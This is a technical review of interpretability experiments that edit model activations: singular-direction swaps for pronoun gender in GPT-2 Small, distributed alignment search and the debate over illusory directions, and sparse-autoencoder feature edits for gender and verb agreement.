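Some answers flipped the wrong way even at the highest amplifications. The model had wrongly predicted "he" on a few feminine prompts before the edit, and an edit meant to produce "he" changed a third to a half of these answers to "she". The rates are all multiples of one sixth, so there were probably six such prompts. The flips may be because the edit moves a prompt's coefficients to the masculine average. If the coefficients are already more masculine than that average, the edit makes them slightly more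 feminine, and amplification makes this small change large.

The paper gives no flip rate for a single direction, so it doesn't show whether changing L10.H9.SV0 alone would turn "he" into "she". The closest result comes from editing only the feminine directions, which flipped 3 of 106 answers without amplification. The paper also doesn't list every direction in each edit. Its table of selected directions contains two masculine and two feminine ones that the mask kept, so "all" means at least four. It could mean more if it includes some directions for "they" and "their" that the mask also kept.

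### How much of the gender signal the directions carry

The edit turns "he" into "she" much more often than the reverse, even though it adds on average the same vector in both cases, with opposite signs. The logit differences suggest that most of this asymmetry comes from something other than the edit.

Raising the amplification from 1 to 2 lowers the average by 2.72 for masculine prompts and 2.74 for feminine ones, so the effect per unit is nearly identical. Extending each line back to an edit of size zero should give the unedited averages, +2.53 and +2.84, but it gives about +1.6 and +3.75. In both cases the edited scores favour "she" by about 0.9 more than they should, whatever the size of the edit. The masculine-only and feminine-only experiments have the same offset. A mismatch in how the researchers computed the edited and unedited scores, such as a different treatment of a bias term,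 would explain it, but they don't discuss the discrepancy.

If the offset is an artefact, the true average after an unamplified swap of all the directions is about −0.2 for masculine prompts and +0.1 for feminine ones. The model would then be close to evenly split in both cases, and the 83.5% flip rate would overstate the effect for one gender while the 4.7% rate would understate it for the other.

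Masculine and feminine prompts start 5.4 apart (2.53 + 2.84), and a swap at natural size moves the output by 2.7. By this rough estimate, the selected directions account for about half of the difference through their direct effect on the output, a large share for a handful of directions out of 9,360. The masculine ones supply about 1.0 of the 2.7 and the feminine ones about 1.7. Other components account for the rest, and they still push the output toward the original pronoun after the swap. Twofold amplification roughly offsets their effect.

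Amplification produces margins that the model doesn't show on its own. A logit difference of 2.84 makes one pronoun about 17 times as likely as the other, while a difference of −42 makes the other pronoun more than a billion billion times as likely. The paper summarises the 20-fold results in a separate table, where the changes for the partial swaps are wrong. The table lists −21.38 for the masculine directions and −19.93 for the feminine ones, but the paper's own averages give −20.68 and −30.43.

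### Why amplified flips prove little

Ahmad and colleagues add the edit after the last layer, when only the final normalisation and the conversion to logits remain. No later layers run on the edited vector, so the edit can't trigger a hidden pathway in them, which is a common worry. Half of the pathways that Liu and Chen planted respond when an edit goes beyond the natural values along a direction in which activations normally vary, as a 20-fold edit does.

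The late edit, though, tests only the direct route from a head to the output. L9.H7.SV1 writes to the stream in layer 9, and layers 10 and 11 can normally read what it writes. In this experiment, both layers have already run on the original value before the edit. The results don't show how much the output depends on that indirect route, or how it would change if the edit took place inside the head.

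If a direction raises "she" more than "he", adding enough of it will almost always put "she" ahead, whatever the prompt. Multiplying the direction by the unembedding matrix had already shown which words it raises. A flip at 10-fold or 20-fold amplification confirms that calculation, but it isn't evidence that the model normally uses the direction to choose a pronoun. The unamplified results are better evidence for that.

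L11.H7.SV0 would have made a good control. A swap at natural size changes its contribution by only 0.4, because the two averages are so similar. At 20-fold amplification the change would be 8.4, almost exactly the change in L10.H9.SV0 without amplification. So an edit strong enough to guarantee a flip can also make a direction that barely distinguishes gender look important. The paper doesn't report this test or any test with amplified directions unrelated to gender.

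High amplification also makes the prompt matter less. The final normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size, so as the edit grows, the original activation makes up less of the result. This effect begins to show in the table of flip rates, where each extra unit of amplification lowers the logit difference by 2.7 at first but by only 1.6 between 15 and 20. At 20, the average logit difference is about a fifth short of where a straight line would put it, which implies that the edit has made the vector about a quarter longer.

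*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) shows how researchers can check for this. It compares edited activations in Gemma 3, a Google model, with the natural variation between 3,000 trials. The edited vectors were between 0.91 and 1.10 times their original length, while the natural range was 0.90 to 1.11. Ahmad and colleagues report no such comparison. They argue that the learned mask keeps activations within their expected distribution, but this argument doesn't cover the amplified swaps. Even the 15-fold scaling that Grant and colleagues mention is about half as extreme as the equivalent coefficient for L10.H9.SV0 at the highest setting.

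### One model and one kind of sentence

These results come from GPT-2 Small, and Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether the method works on larger models or on models trained to follow instructions. They conclude that the directions are modular mechanisms that control the pronoun, but they measured only the pronoun. They edited a single position and read a single next word, so there is no continuation to check for other changes. Their algorithm also records the score for "they", but the published results give only "he" and "she".

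The prompts are also narrow. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) expanded the pronoun task from a notebook with only five examples, using the 1,000 most popular American baby names for each gender in 2000. Ahmad and colleagues added to that dataset and ended up with 1,000 prompts for training, 155 for validation and 307 for testing. The examples they print all have the form "So [name] is a [description], isn't". In each, the name comes near the beginning, nobody else appears, and the sentence almost has to continue with a pronoun.

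*Beyond Patching* (2026) tests the same task more widely, using 18 templates with sentences such as "After the long meeting, Ronald said that", where the name comes later and a clause follows. It doesn't test these singular directions, so it is unknown whether L10.H9.SV0 has the same average coefficients on those prompts. The edit takes its target values from averages over prompts of the original form, so even an unamplified swap could fall outside the natural range in a different sentence. Its effect in longer prompts that mention more than one person is a separate question.

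## Swapping learned subspaces between two prompts

Singular directions are fixed by the weights, so gender may not lie along any of them. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, searches all the directions in an activation for the one that best changes the answer when its value is swapped between two prompts. This wider search finds stronger edits, but it can also find a direction that changes the answer even though the model doesn't normally use it. Researchers disagree about how to tell when this has happened.

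### How DAS learns a direction

DAS needs pairs of prompts that differ in one property, such as "John walked because" (the base) and "Jane walked because" (the source). It also needs a layer and a token position at which to make the edit. Training then repeats five steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and record the two activations, *b* and *s*.
2. Multiply each activation by a rotation matrix *R*, which describes the same vector along a new set of axes.
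3. Replace the first *k* rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source.
4. Rotate the result back and run the rest of the model on it.
5. Compare the output with the desired word, here "she", and adjust *R* by gradient descent. The model's own weights stay fixed.

If *M* is a diagonal matrix with *k* ones followed by zeros, the edited activation is

*h′* = *R*ᵀ [ *M R s* + (*I* − *M*) *R b* ]

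When *k* = 1, the edit depends only on the first row of *R*. If *a* is that row, the edit is the ordinary swap along *a*, and learning the rotation is just a way to search for *a*.

The rotation matters because a property can be spread over many neurons. Suppose two neurons have activations (−1, −1) for "he" and (1, 1) for "she". Swapping only the first neuron's activation gives (1, −1), which matches neither pronoun. After a 45-degree rotation, gender occupies a single coordinate, and swapping that coordinate and rotating back gives (1, 1).

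In plain DAS, researchers choose *k* themselves. Boundless DAS learns *k* together with the rotation. Zhengxuan Wu and others introduced this method in a 2023 study of the instruction-tuned model Alpaca. It replaces the ones and zeros in *M* with weights that are near 1 for the first coordinates and drop towards 0 past a learned boundary. A coordinate with a weight of 0.3 takes 30% of its value from the source and 70% from the base. The drop becomes steeper during training until nearly every weight is 0 or 1, and the boundary then gives *k*, the number of coordinates to swap.

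Researchers often report the result as interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps that produce the output a hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis might be that the model stores the gender of the name and later picks the matching pronoun. If half the pairs contain two names of the same gender, the hypothesis predicts no change for those pairs, so an edit that does nothing has an IIA of 50%. An edit that always produces "she" also has an IIA of 50% if the genders are balanced. An IIA of 60% is therefore weak evidence, although a flip rate of 60% would be fairly strong. A high IIA does rule out a constant push towards one word, which a flip rate measured in one direction can't.

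### One-dimensional swaps in CausalGym

CausalGym compares DAS with other ways of choosing a direction, using 29 tasks. Arora and colleagues adapted 28 of them from SyntaxGym, an older collection of grammar tests. These include tests of verb agreement, sentences that mislead the reader partway through, and words like "any" that need a negation. In the one new task, agr_gender, the model has to continue "John walked because" with "he" and "Jane walked because" with "she".

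Every method swaps one direction in the residual stream, and the methods differ only in how they pick that direction. Only DAS uses the model's output to pick it. DAS minimises −ln *p′*(source's word), where *p′* is the probability after the swap, over 100 training steps of four examples each. In the largest model the direction has 4,096 entries, which is more than enough to fit those 400 examples.

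To measure how much of the effect comes from this freedom, Arora and colleagues added a control task. They kept the prompts but replaced the target "he" with "dog" and "she" with "give". The name John gives no basis for predicting "dog", so a method that succeeds on this task has created the connection itself. Selectivity is the effect on the real task minus the effect on the control task. The table gives the effect, as a log odds-ratio, and the selectivity for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. For comparison, the last row shows the result of replacing the entire activation.

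| Method | How it picks the direction | Effect, all tasks | Selectivity, all tasks | Effect, gender | Selectivity, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | Trains on the output after the swap | 9.95 | 2.48 | 4.18 | 3.15 |
| Linear probe | Uses the weights of a classifier that separates the two groups | 3.42 | 3.79 | 3.58 | 4.08 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts one group's average from the other's | 2.91 | 2.85 | 1.37 | 1.99 |
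| *k*-means | Joins the centres of two clusters found without labels | 1.87 | 1.54 | 0.56 | 1.07 |
| Principal component | Takes the direction of greatest variation | 1.81 | 1.50 | 0.56 | 1.07 |
| Linear discriminant | Adjusts the difference in means for variation within groups | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Random | Picks at random | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Whole vector | Replaces everything | 4.20 | 4.36 | 3.81 | 4.20 |

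A selectivity higher than the effect means that the swap pushed "dog" and "give" the wrong way at some positions.

DAS has by far the largest effect across all tasks, but most of it disappears once the control task is subtracted. At the positions where DAS works best, its effect with the arbitrary words must be at least 7.47 (9.95 − 2.48). Even more of the effect disappears when the model chooses between "any" and "some", where the effect is 10.46 and the selectivity is 1.16. For gender, however, most of the effect is specific to the pronouns. The effect is 4.18, which multiplies the odds of the other pronoun by about 65.

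The ranking on the gender task varies with model size. Where Arora and colleagues trained two probes, the table shows the one with the larger effect.

| Pythia model | Model's accuracy | DAS effect | Probe effect | Whole-vector effect | DAS selectivity | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 58% | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| 31M | 85% | 2.50 | 1.74 | 2.04 | 2.38 | 1.81 |
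| 70M | 95% | 3.29 | 2.95 | 2.99 | 1.68 | 2.75 |
| 160M | 99% | 5.64 | 3.89 | 4.35 | 4.85 | 4.30 |
| 410M | 100% | 3.86 | 2.99 | 4.01 | 2.77 | 3.06 |
| 1B | 100% | 4.72 | 2.43 | 3.85 | 3.66 | 3.00 |
| 1.4B | 100% | 3.62 | 2.58 | 3.24 | 2.59 | 2.66 |
| 2.8B | 100% | 4.99 | 2.53 | 3.54 | 4.21 | 2.63 |
| 6.9B | 99% | 4.18 | 3.58 | 3.81 | 3.15 | 4.08 |

DAS has a larger effect than the probe in every model except the smallest, which barely does the task. But the probe is more selective in five of the nine models, a respectable result given that it was trained without the model's output. Each sentence mentions only one person, so the experiment doesn't test whether either direction would work among distracting sentences about somebody else.

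In seven of the nine models, swapping one direction also has a larger effect than replacing the whole vector. The gap is usually modest for gender. Across all tasks in the largest model, the effect is 9.95 for one direction and 4.20 for the whole vector, so DAS often makes the model more confident in the source's word than the source's own activation does. The training objective encourages this because it rewards every increase in that word's probability, even past a natural level.

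### How a swap can work through an unused direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a one-dimensional swap can change the output through a direction that the model doesn't normally use. This can happen even though the feature's new value comes from a real prompt, which makes the swap seem safer than the amplified edits to singular directions.

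The simplest case needs only two coordinates. The first differs between the prompts but doesn't affect later layers. The second does affect later layers, but it is 0 in every prompt. If the base is (−1, 0) and the source is (1, 0), swapping either coordinate alone leaves the output unchanged.

Now swap along the diagonal, *a* = (1, 1)/√2:

- The feature's value is −1/√2 in the base and 1/√2 in the source, a difference of √2.
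- Moving √2 along *a* adds (1, 1) to the activation.
- The edited activation is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The second coordinate is now 1, a value it never has in a real prompt, so the output changes. Makelov and colleagues call the first coordinate a causally disconnected direction and the second a dormant direction. The disconnected coordinate determines how far the swap moves the activation, and because the swap is along the diagonal, half of that movement is along the dormant direction.

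Training favors the direction with the strongest effect, so it is likely to find the diagonal even if nobody intends it to. If *a* makes an angle *θ* with the first axis, the swap changes the second coordinate by 2 cos *θ* sin *θ*, or sin 2*θ*, which is largest at 45 degrees.

A subspace swap can even get a perfect score without changing the unit that carries the information. Makelov and colleagues describe a network that returns its input *x* unchanged. Its three hidden units have values (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third, so only the third unit carries *x* to the output. With a base input of 3 and a source input of 5, swapping along the diagonal of the first two units changes the hidden values from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3). The output becomes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, which matches the source. The same swap works for every pair of inputs, so its interchange intervention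 accuracy (IIA) is 100%.

Transformer MLP layers provide both ingredients. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons and writes to a 768-dimensional residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron activations have no effect on anything later. The MLP's output weights can also produce almost any direction in the stream, including directions that affect later heads.

Suppose an early head writes a name's gender to the residual stream and a late head uses it. Every MLP layer in between receives this gender signal, so its activations will probably vary with gender, including along directions that its output weights map to zero. Each layer will probably also have a dormant direction that can reproduce the signal. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect to find a misleading direction in nearly every such layer. A pronoun experiment that trained DAS on one of these layers could succeed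 even if the layer normally had no effect on the pronoun.

### Name order and factual recall

To test this in a real model, Makelov and colleagues used indirect object identification, a task in which GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model does this. Heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal that amounts to "ignore the first name" or "ignore the second name". Heads in layers 9 to 11 use the signal to choose which name to copy. The MLP in layer 8 contributes very little.

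The source prompt reverses the two names in the opening sentence, so its signal is "ignore the first name". The first name in the base prompt is Mary, so transferring this signal should make the model answer "John". The correct answer to the source prompt is also "Mary", so the experiment can distinguish transferring the signal from copying the source's answer.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction in the neurons of the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. They calculated a third direction without DAS, from how changes in the stream affect the attention of the name-copying heads. Then they split each direction into the part that later weights use and the part that they ignore. The table shows the average fall in the logit difference as a percentage of its original size. At 100% the two names are tied, and above 100% the wrong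 name has the higher logit. The last column is a flip rate, which they call "interchange accuracy".

| What the swap replaces | Fall in logit difference | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its used part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its ignored part only | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
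| Its used part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its ignored part only | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Attention-based direction in the stream | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| Its used part only | 106.5% | 40.6% |
| Its ignored part only | 2.2% | 0.0% |

In the MLP, swapping along the DAS direction removes nearly half of the model's preference for the right name. As in the two-coordinate example, most of this effect depends on the ignored part of the direction, which cannot influence the output by itself. The ignored and used parts have lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, which also matches the proportions in that example. In the residual stream, the used part produces almost all of the effect.

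However, the MLP direction hardly ever flips an answer. Makelov and colleagues point out that several components usually contribute to one signal, and that three components with an effect this large would together reliably change the prediction. That is a good reason to take a 46.7% shift seriously, but anyone who looked only at flip rates would have dismissed this direction.

They also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect. Random weights can't contain a learned mechanism for tracking names, so this is strong evidence that the search can create an effect by itself. Swapping 100 dimensions instead of one made the effect only a little stronger.

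Factual recall gave clearer flips. In the conference version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) selected 40 pairs of facts, covering eight relations, that GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) recalls correctly. For each pair, they used DAS to swap a direction in an MLP. To make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", for example, they swapped the direction at the last token of the landmark's name. The swaps strongly changed which fact the model recalled. The effect disappeared when they removed the ignored part of the direction, and replacing the whole MLP activation did almost nothing.

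The two prompts' activations again differed mainly along dimensions that have no effect on the output, which fits the explanation. The difference between the activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the ignored part of the direction and about 0.4 with the used part, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. Makelov and colleagues also show that such a swap corresponds to a small edit of the MLP's weights, which bears on whether successfully editing a fact can reveal where a model stores it.

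### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the definition of an illusion, so a test based on that definition can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues themselves accept. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how the directions were trained and evaluated in the experiments, but they credit the examples with moving the field forward.

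The three-unit network shows why the definition is hard to pin down. Its hidden values are *x* times (1, 0, 1), and its output weights are (0, 2, 1). A swap along a direction *a* of length one therefore changes the output by

(*x′* − *x*) × [*a*·(1, 0, 1)] × [*a*·(0, 2, 1)]

where *x′* is the source input. Any direction for which the two bracketed numbers multiply to 1 gives a perfect swap. For the third unit they are 1 and 1, and for the diagonal they are 1/√2 and √2. If one rotates the axes so that the diagonal becomes a unit, that unit stores *x*/√2 and the output weights multiply it by √2. It now looks like the normal carrier of the signal, and the original third unit has become a mixture of a disconnected direction and a dormant one.

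Makelov and colleagues make this point about their own example, where they call the distinction artificial. They argue that in a transformer, the equivalent rotation would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream that bypasses them. They consider such mixtures poor explanations because attention heads and MLPs seem to do different jobs. This is reasonable, but it makes the term "illusion" depend on a prior view of which parts of a model are real units.

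Even a single MLP could be read as containing two real features whose effects cancel. In the two-coordinate case, a swap along (1, 1) raises the dormant coordinate by 1, while a swap along (1, −1) lowers it by 1. A whole-activation swap does both, so the dormant coordinate doesn't change. Makelov and colleagues concede that they have no definition of the true explanation that would rule this reading out, but they think it unlikely, because strong features should rarely cancel almost exactly and few components usually matter for any one task. The experiment with random weights seems the most persuasive argument against it, because it produces the same pattern where training can't have created a cancelling pair.

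The evidence is mixed on whether training and evaluation are to blame. Each factual direction was learned from a single pair of facts, which makes overfitting more likely. The conference version, whose authors include Geiger, reports signs that the effect is strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. Both points support the reply. But the researchers tested the MLP direction for name order on names, objects, places and sentence templates that were not in its training data, so simple memorisation doesn't explain its effect.

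Users of DAS would worry most about a direction that works on new prompts, flips most answers and still depends on a dormant pathway, but neither experiment covers this case. The name-order direction in the MLP works on new prompts but rarely flips the answer. The factual directions change the answer, but DAS fitted each one to a single pair.

### Checks on a learned direction

Several checks help to distinguish a direction that the model uses from one that only works when somebody edits it:

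- **Remove the part that later weights ignore.** If the effect mostly survives, the direction probably doesn't depend on the diagonal trick. For an MLP, the ignored part is whatever its output matrix maps to zero. No direction in GPT-2 Small's residual stream after layer 8 is ignored by all later components, so Makelov and colleagues used only what three name-copying heads respond to.
- **Swap the whole component.** When one direction has a large effect and the full activation has none, the effect is either new or normally cancelled.
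- **Measure how much each part varies between prompts.** A used part that barely varies is dormant, and its effect must come from elsewhere.
- **Find what writes to the direction and what uses it.** In the name-order task, the heads in layers 7 and 8 write to the DAS direction in the stream. It has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the attention-based direction, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors.
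- **Repeat the search where it should fail.** Random weights, an untrained model and arbitrary target words all serve this purpose.

Removing the ignored part is an incomplete test. In the three-unit network, it turns the diagonal and the third unit into the same direction, (0, 2, 1)/√5, and a swap along that direction is perfect. The test can distinguish the two only if we treat the third unit as a separate component, which is the assumption in dispute.

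### How much freedom a learned alignment can have

Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS in the residual stream, where an earlier component can't send its signal around the edit at that position. But DAS can still create a false connection there. CausalGym makes all its swaps in the stream, and DAS still learned to produce "dog" and "give". The diagonal trick probably explains this as well. A direction can combine one component that differs between John and Jane with another that favours "dog" over "give", so the difference between the names determines which of two unrelated words the model produces.

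Arora and colleagues also applied DAS to versions of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model saved earlier in training. DAS had an effect at every stage they tested, including before the model had learned anything. They cite a similar result for a variant of DAS in the 2023 Alpaca study. An effect in a trained model therefore needs to be clearly larger than the effect of the same search in an untrained one.

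CausalGym allows only one linear direction. Swapping more coordinates gives the search more freedom, and swapping all of them reveals nothing about where gender is within the activation. Replacing the rotation with a more flexible function creates a different problem. If researchers can use any reversible function to split an activation into a "gender" coordinate and the rest, and the rest differs for every prompt, then a swap creates a combination of the two that no prompt supplies. The function can map each new combination to any unused activation that produces the predicted word.

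With that much freedom, IIA can reach 100% on a fixed set of prompts for almost any hypothesis, if enough activations produce each word. A rotation can't treat every combination separately because it must use the same directions for all prompts. This restriction, together with tests on new prompts, allows a high IIA to count as evidence about the model.

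## Edits to sparse-autoencoder features

A researcher who uses DAS has to choose a property in advance and supply pairs of prompts that differ in it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns thousands of directions from ordinary text, and the researcher then looks through them for features related to gender or number. SAE training doesn't use the answer that an edit should produce, so it can't construct a direction just to get that answer, as DAS can. But it is still easy for the researcher to choose the wrong features.

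### How an SAE divides an activation

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder computes one value per feature from the activation *h*:

*z* = *σ*(*Eh* + *c*)

*E* is a learned matrix, *c* is a learned vector, and *σ* turns negative values, and often small positive ones, into zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the values that remain:

*ĥ* = *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *b* is a constant vector and each *d* is a fixed direction of length one. Training brings *ĥ* close to *h* while keeping most of the values at zero. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained GPT-2 SAEs with 3,072 features, at most 64 of which could be active at any token.

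The copy is never perfect. If *e* = *h* − *ĥ* is the reconstruction error, the activation is the sum of the constant, the active features and *e*. Someone who wants to change feature *j* from *z*ⱼ to *z*ⱼ′ could change it in the decoder's sum and pass the result to the next layer, but this would throw *e* away. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, add the error back, as many researchers do. Everything except the chosen feature then cancels:

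*h*′ = *h* + (*z*ⱼ′ − *z*ⱼ) *d*ⱼ

This is an ordinary edit along one direction, except that the encoder determines how far to move.

Discarding the error changes the output even when no feature has changed. When Delisle and Tan replaced GPT-2's activations in one layer with the SAE's copies, the probability of the correct next token fell by about 8% on average (a geometric mean). In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, it fell by about 21%. A researcher who compares an edited copy with the original activation therefore measures both this damage and the effect of the edit.

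SAE features also differ from the directions in earlier experiments in that they can't have negative values. A single direction can run from masculine to feminine, but an SAE feature is either off or on to some degree. An SAE therefore tends to use a separate feature for each gender, or a feature for only one.

### Circuits for verb agreement

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) used SAEs to trace how Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B choose between singular and plural verbs. They looked for a circuit, a set of features that together account for the choice. Their prompts came in pairs that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, such as "The girl that the teacher sees" and "The girls that the teacher sees", which call for "has" and "have".

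They used integrated gradients, the approximation that Veloso and Schütze applied to neurons, to estimate the effect of swapping each feature between the two prompts, and kept the features with the largest effects. They also allowed the reconstruction error at each point in the model to be a member of the circuit. They then set everything outside the circuit to its average and measured how much of the preference for the right verb remained. About 100 members preserved most of it in Pythia, and about 500 in Gemma. Preserving half of it with neurons took around 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma.

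The comparison with neurons favors the SAEs, because an error term is a whole vector and a neuron is one number. Removing the residual-stream error terms severely disrupted the model, so they evidently carry information that the features don't capture. Marks and colleagues also excluded the first third of each circuit from the test, since early features tend to respond to particular words that don't recur in new prompts.

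Ablating a few features from the circuit eliminated the preference for the right verb but did not reverse it. Achieving the same effect by ablating neurons took hundreds of them in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

For sentences with a clause between subject and verb, Marks and colleagues read through smaller circuits, with 86 members in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. Some features detect the subject's number, some detect where the clause begins or ends, and others promote singular or plural verbs. Gemma also has features that stay active from the noun to the end of its phrase. These circuits preserve only about a fifth of the models' preference, so this account leaves much unexplained.

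### Removing gender from an occupation classifier

Marks and colleagues also used SAE features to remove a property. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses from short biographies. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could do the task perfectly by recognising gender. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

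The classifier was a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M or Gemma-2-2B. Marks and colleagues used a method they call SHIFT, which starts by finding the circuit behind the classifier's decisions. This circuit had 67 features in Pythia and 46 in Gemma. They looked up each feature on Neuronpedia, a website that shows the texts that most activate a feature and the words it promotes. They judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant to the occupation, many because they related to gender, and set those features to zero. They then retrained the linear layer on the original, biased training set.

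The table gives accuracies on the test set. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender (professor for men and nurse for women), so 50% is ideal. The worst group is the one of the four with the lowest accuracy.

| Classifier | Pythia: occupation | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: occupation | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
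| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Same number of random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Chosen features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| Chosen features removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

The first row implies that the original Pythia classifier was right about 99% of the male professors and female nurses but only about a quarter of the female professors and male nurses. Removing the chosen features eliminated most of this gap in Pythia. In Gemma, it removed the influence of gender but also made the classifier worse at identifying occupations, which retraining corrected.

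The retraining result is probably the best evidence in the experiment. Gender still predicted the label perfectly in the training set, so the new linear layer should have learned to use it again if it could. It barely did, which suggests that little usable gender information remained in its input. Ablating neurons was much less effective. Even when Marks and colleagues used labels from the balanced set to choose which 55 Pythia neurons to ablate, the answers still matched gender 73.2% of the time.

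However, the people who judged the features had also designed the dataset and knew that gender was the problem, so the experiment doesn't show how well SHIFT works for someone who has to discover an unknown bias. It also edited dozens of features rather than one, and it measured a classifier's decisions, not the text the model generates.

### A one-way flip between "man" and "woman"

*Micro-experiment*, an informal experiment in a forum post, looked at how Gemma-2-2B completes "John was a young" and "Mary was a young". Its top predictions were "man" and "woman", respectively. The author used Neuronpedia to draw attribution graphs, which show the features that contribute to a prediction, and then steered groups of gender features.

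Steering the female features by −0.1 changed "woman" to "man", but steering the male features by −0.5 or even −1.0 didn't produce a female noun. Gender features supplied 73.8% of the measured push towards "woman" but only 28.8% of the push towards "man". The rest came from features for "young" and for people in general. The author concluded that male is Gemma's default for people and that extra features are needed to make a person female.

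To see why the one-way flip points to a default, suppose that the model compares the two nouns like this:

logit(man) − logit(woman) = *D* + *M* − *F*

*M* and *F* are the pushes from male and female features, and *D* is whatever push towards "man" remains when both are off. If *D* is 0, removing *F* from a Mary prompt or *M* from a John prompt leaves a tie, and reversing either one flips the answer.

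Suppose instead that *D* is 2, with *M* = 1 for John and *F* = 5 for Mary. The model favors "man" by 3 for John and "woman" by 3 for Mary, so its outputs look just as balanced. But removing either *F* or *M* gives "man" by 2, and reversing *M* still gives "man" by 1. Linguists would call the female value "marked", since it requires its own signal. On this account, adding the female features would be the way to get "woman" from a John prompt, but the post doesn't report that test.

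Another possible explanation is that the author missed some important male features, so steering the ones in the group had little effect. The male default may also result partly from how the SAE-style features divide up the activation. If most people in the training text are men, fewer features need to be active when a general "person" feature leans towards "man" and only women have a separate feature.

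The size of the edit is also unclear because the post doesn't define its scale. A value of −0.1 could mean lowering each feature by a tenth or setting it to −0.1 times its normal value, which goes slightly beyond removing it. Positive steering went wrong in a different way, with the model describing John as a young, energetic cat at +0.5 on the male features.

Ahmad and colleagues found a stronger signal for women's names, which is consistent with female being the marked value and male the default. But both their experiment and the one by De Cao and colleagues flipped pronouns by writing in new values rather than removing the old ones, so neither tests for a default.

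### Copying a feature from the subject or from a distractor

An edit that flips a verb may use a feature that responds to the wrong noun. In a sentence that begins "The key near the cabinet", the verb has to agree with "key", but a feature that detects any plural noun would also react if "cabinet" became "cabinets". Delisle and Tan designed a test that penalises such edits. For each prompt, they made a donor that changes the number of the subject and a control that changes only the number of the other noun (the distractor). An edit succeeds if copying feature values from the donor flips the model's preference between "is" and "are", but copying values for the same features from the control does not.

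The edit keeps the reconstruction error in place:

*h*′ = *h* + *λ* × the sum, over the chosen features, of (*z*ⱼ in the donor − *z*ⱼ in the original) *d*ⱼ

With *λ* = 1, the edit sets each feature to its value in the donor. Delisle and Tan edited a middle layer at every token, except in Pythia-160M, where they edited only the last token. For each model, they started with the 50 features whose removal most worsened its predictions on Wikipedia text. They picked five of these one at a time, each time adding the feature that moved the logits furthest towards the donor's verb. They tested the features on different templates and words from those they used to choose them.

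The table gives the percentage of successful edits, averaged over three SAEs per model. "Filtered" means Delisle and Tan first excluded a small group of suspect features from the ranking.

| Model | Five features, standard ranking | Five features, filtered | One feature, filtered | Five features, filtered, *λ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 8.7 | 49.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
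| Pythia-1.4B | 0.0 | 31.9 | 31.8 | 72.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 47.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8 | 64.8 | 64.5 | 78.7 |

In every model where the edit succeeds at all, the first feature accounts for nearly all of the effect, so "single-feature edit" is almost literally true here. The control edits left the preferred verb unchanged on at least 98% of prompts, and editing five features from a random set never succeeded. The success rates are modest, but they come from a demanding test at natural size. The GPT-2 figure is an average of widely varying rates from three SAEs (3.3%, 6.3% and 17.6%).

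Gemma's result also bears on whether a property needs two features. The full set of prompts is balanced between singular and plural subjects. If the test sample is too, an edit that worked in only one direction could succeed at most half the time. Editing one Gemma feature succeeds on 64.5% of prompts, so switching it on must sometimes produce one verb and switching it off the other. Delisle and Tan don't report the two directions separately, so for GPT-2 or Pythia the flips could all go one way.

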